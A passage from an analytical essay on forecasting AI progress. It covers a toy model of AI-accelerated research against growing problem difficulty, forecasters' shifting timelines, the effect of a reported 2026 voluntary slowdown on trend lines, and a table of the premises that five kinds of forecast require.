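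Other developers' records are less dramatic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI measured frontier progress since August 2025 at 16.4 index points a year, only 17 per cent above Epoch's figure of 14 for the period since late 2024. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

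Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, what happens next depends on two quantities that nobody has measured well. Let C be the index points gained from now on and r the present pace. Suppose that better AI makes research twice as fast for every q points gained, and that the remaining problems become twice as hard for every d points. Then

dC/dt = r × 2^(C/q − C/d).

If q is smaller than d, progress accelerates. With q at 30, d at 60 and r at 29 points a year (the recent slope on METR's chart), the formula reaches infinity in about three years, so it must fail before then. If q is 60 and d is 30, the pace instead halves with every 60 points gained. A single measurement that research is now about twice as fast can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show how speed changes with ability.

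There is good evidence that problems get harder. Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept Moore's law going only through enormous increases in research. He also recalls a hyperbola from 1960 that projected an infinite world population by 2026. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and was not confident.

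Forecasters disagree about how far to move their dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat below 50% chance of superintelligence that fully automates AI research that year, and asks whether people should be so sensitive to the exact set of points on one graph. The question is fair, because a handful of unreleased models makes the difference between a milder and a stronger reading of that graph.

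### Deliberate pauses

Developers might also decide to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Past trends offer little guidance on such a decision, because even in the closest precedent, the American collider that Congress cancelled in 1993, the builders wanted to finish the machine.

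The effect of a pause depends on who pauses and what they stop doing. If horizons double every four months and every developer halts research for three, the best system's horizon will be about 60% of what the trend line predicts, and every forecast date will slip by three months. If only one developer stops, a line through the best models may not change. If developers keep training new models but delay releasing them, the trend in public models will flatten and then jump. An analyst who sees only public models could mistake the delay for a technical limit.

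### Five forecasts and what they need

Forecasts of AI range from the next few months of an existing trend to the arrival of machines that match people at everything. The closer a forecast is to the latter, the harder its additional premises are to support.

| Forecast | Further premise needed | Evidence for the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The next doubling of a measured ability | Present methods and spending continue for some months, and the tests can still measure the best systems | Good for checkable tasks, where Newsroom America reports continued exponential growth. Weaker for tasks that need judgment. |
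| Some new method will carry progress on | Demand and research continue, and better methods are possible | Moderate. Reinforcement learning added to training on text, and computing went through several changes of mechanism, but few cases are available. |
| The date of the new method | It becomes ready about when the present methods slow | Weak. Nobody knows when the present methods will slow, and developers may pause. |
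| The new method's rate of improvement | Whatever sets the present rate will also set the next one | Very weak. The rate on Epoch's index nearly doubled in 2024, and nobody has measured how AI research assistance and harder problems will balance. |
| Arrival at human-level ability | Some score on the tests corresponds to human-level ability in real work, and growth continues until systems reach it | Weak. Naam found horizons in real work 33 to 41 times shorter than those inferred from test scores, and the date inherits the uncertainty about methods and rates. |
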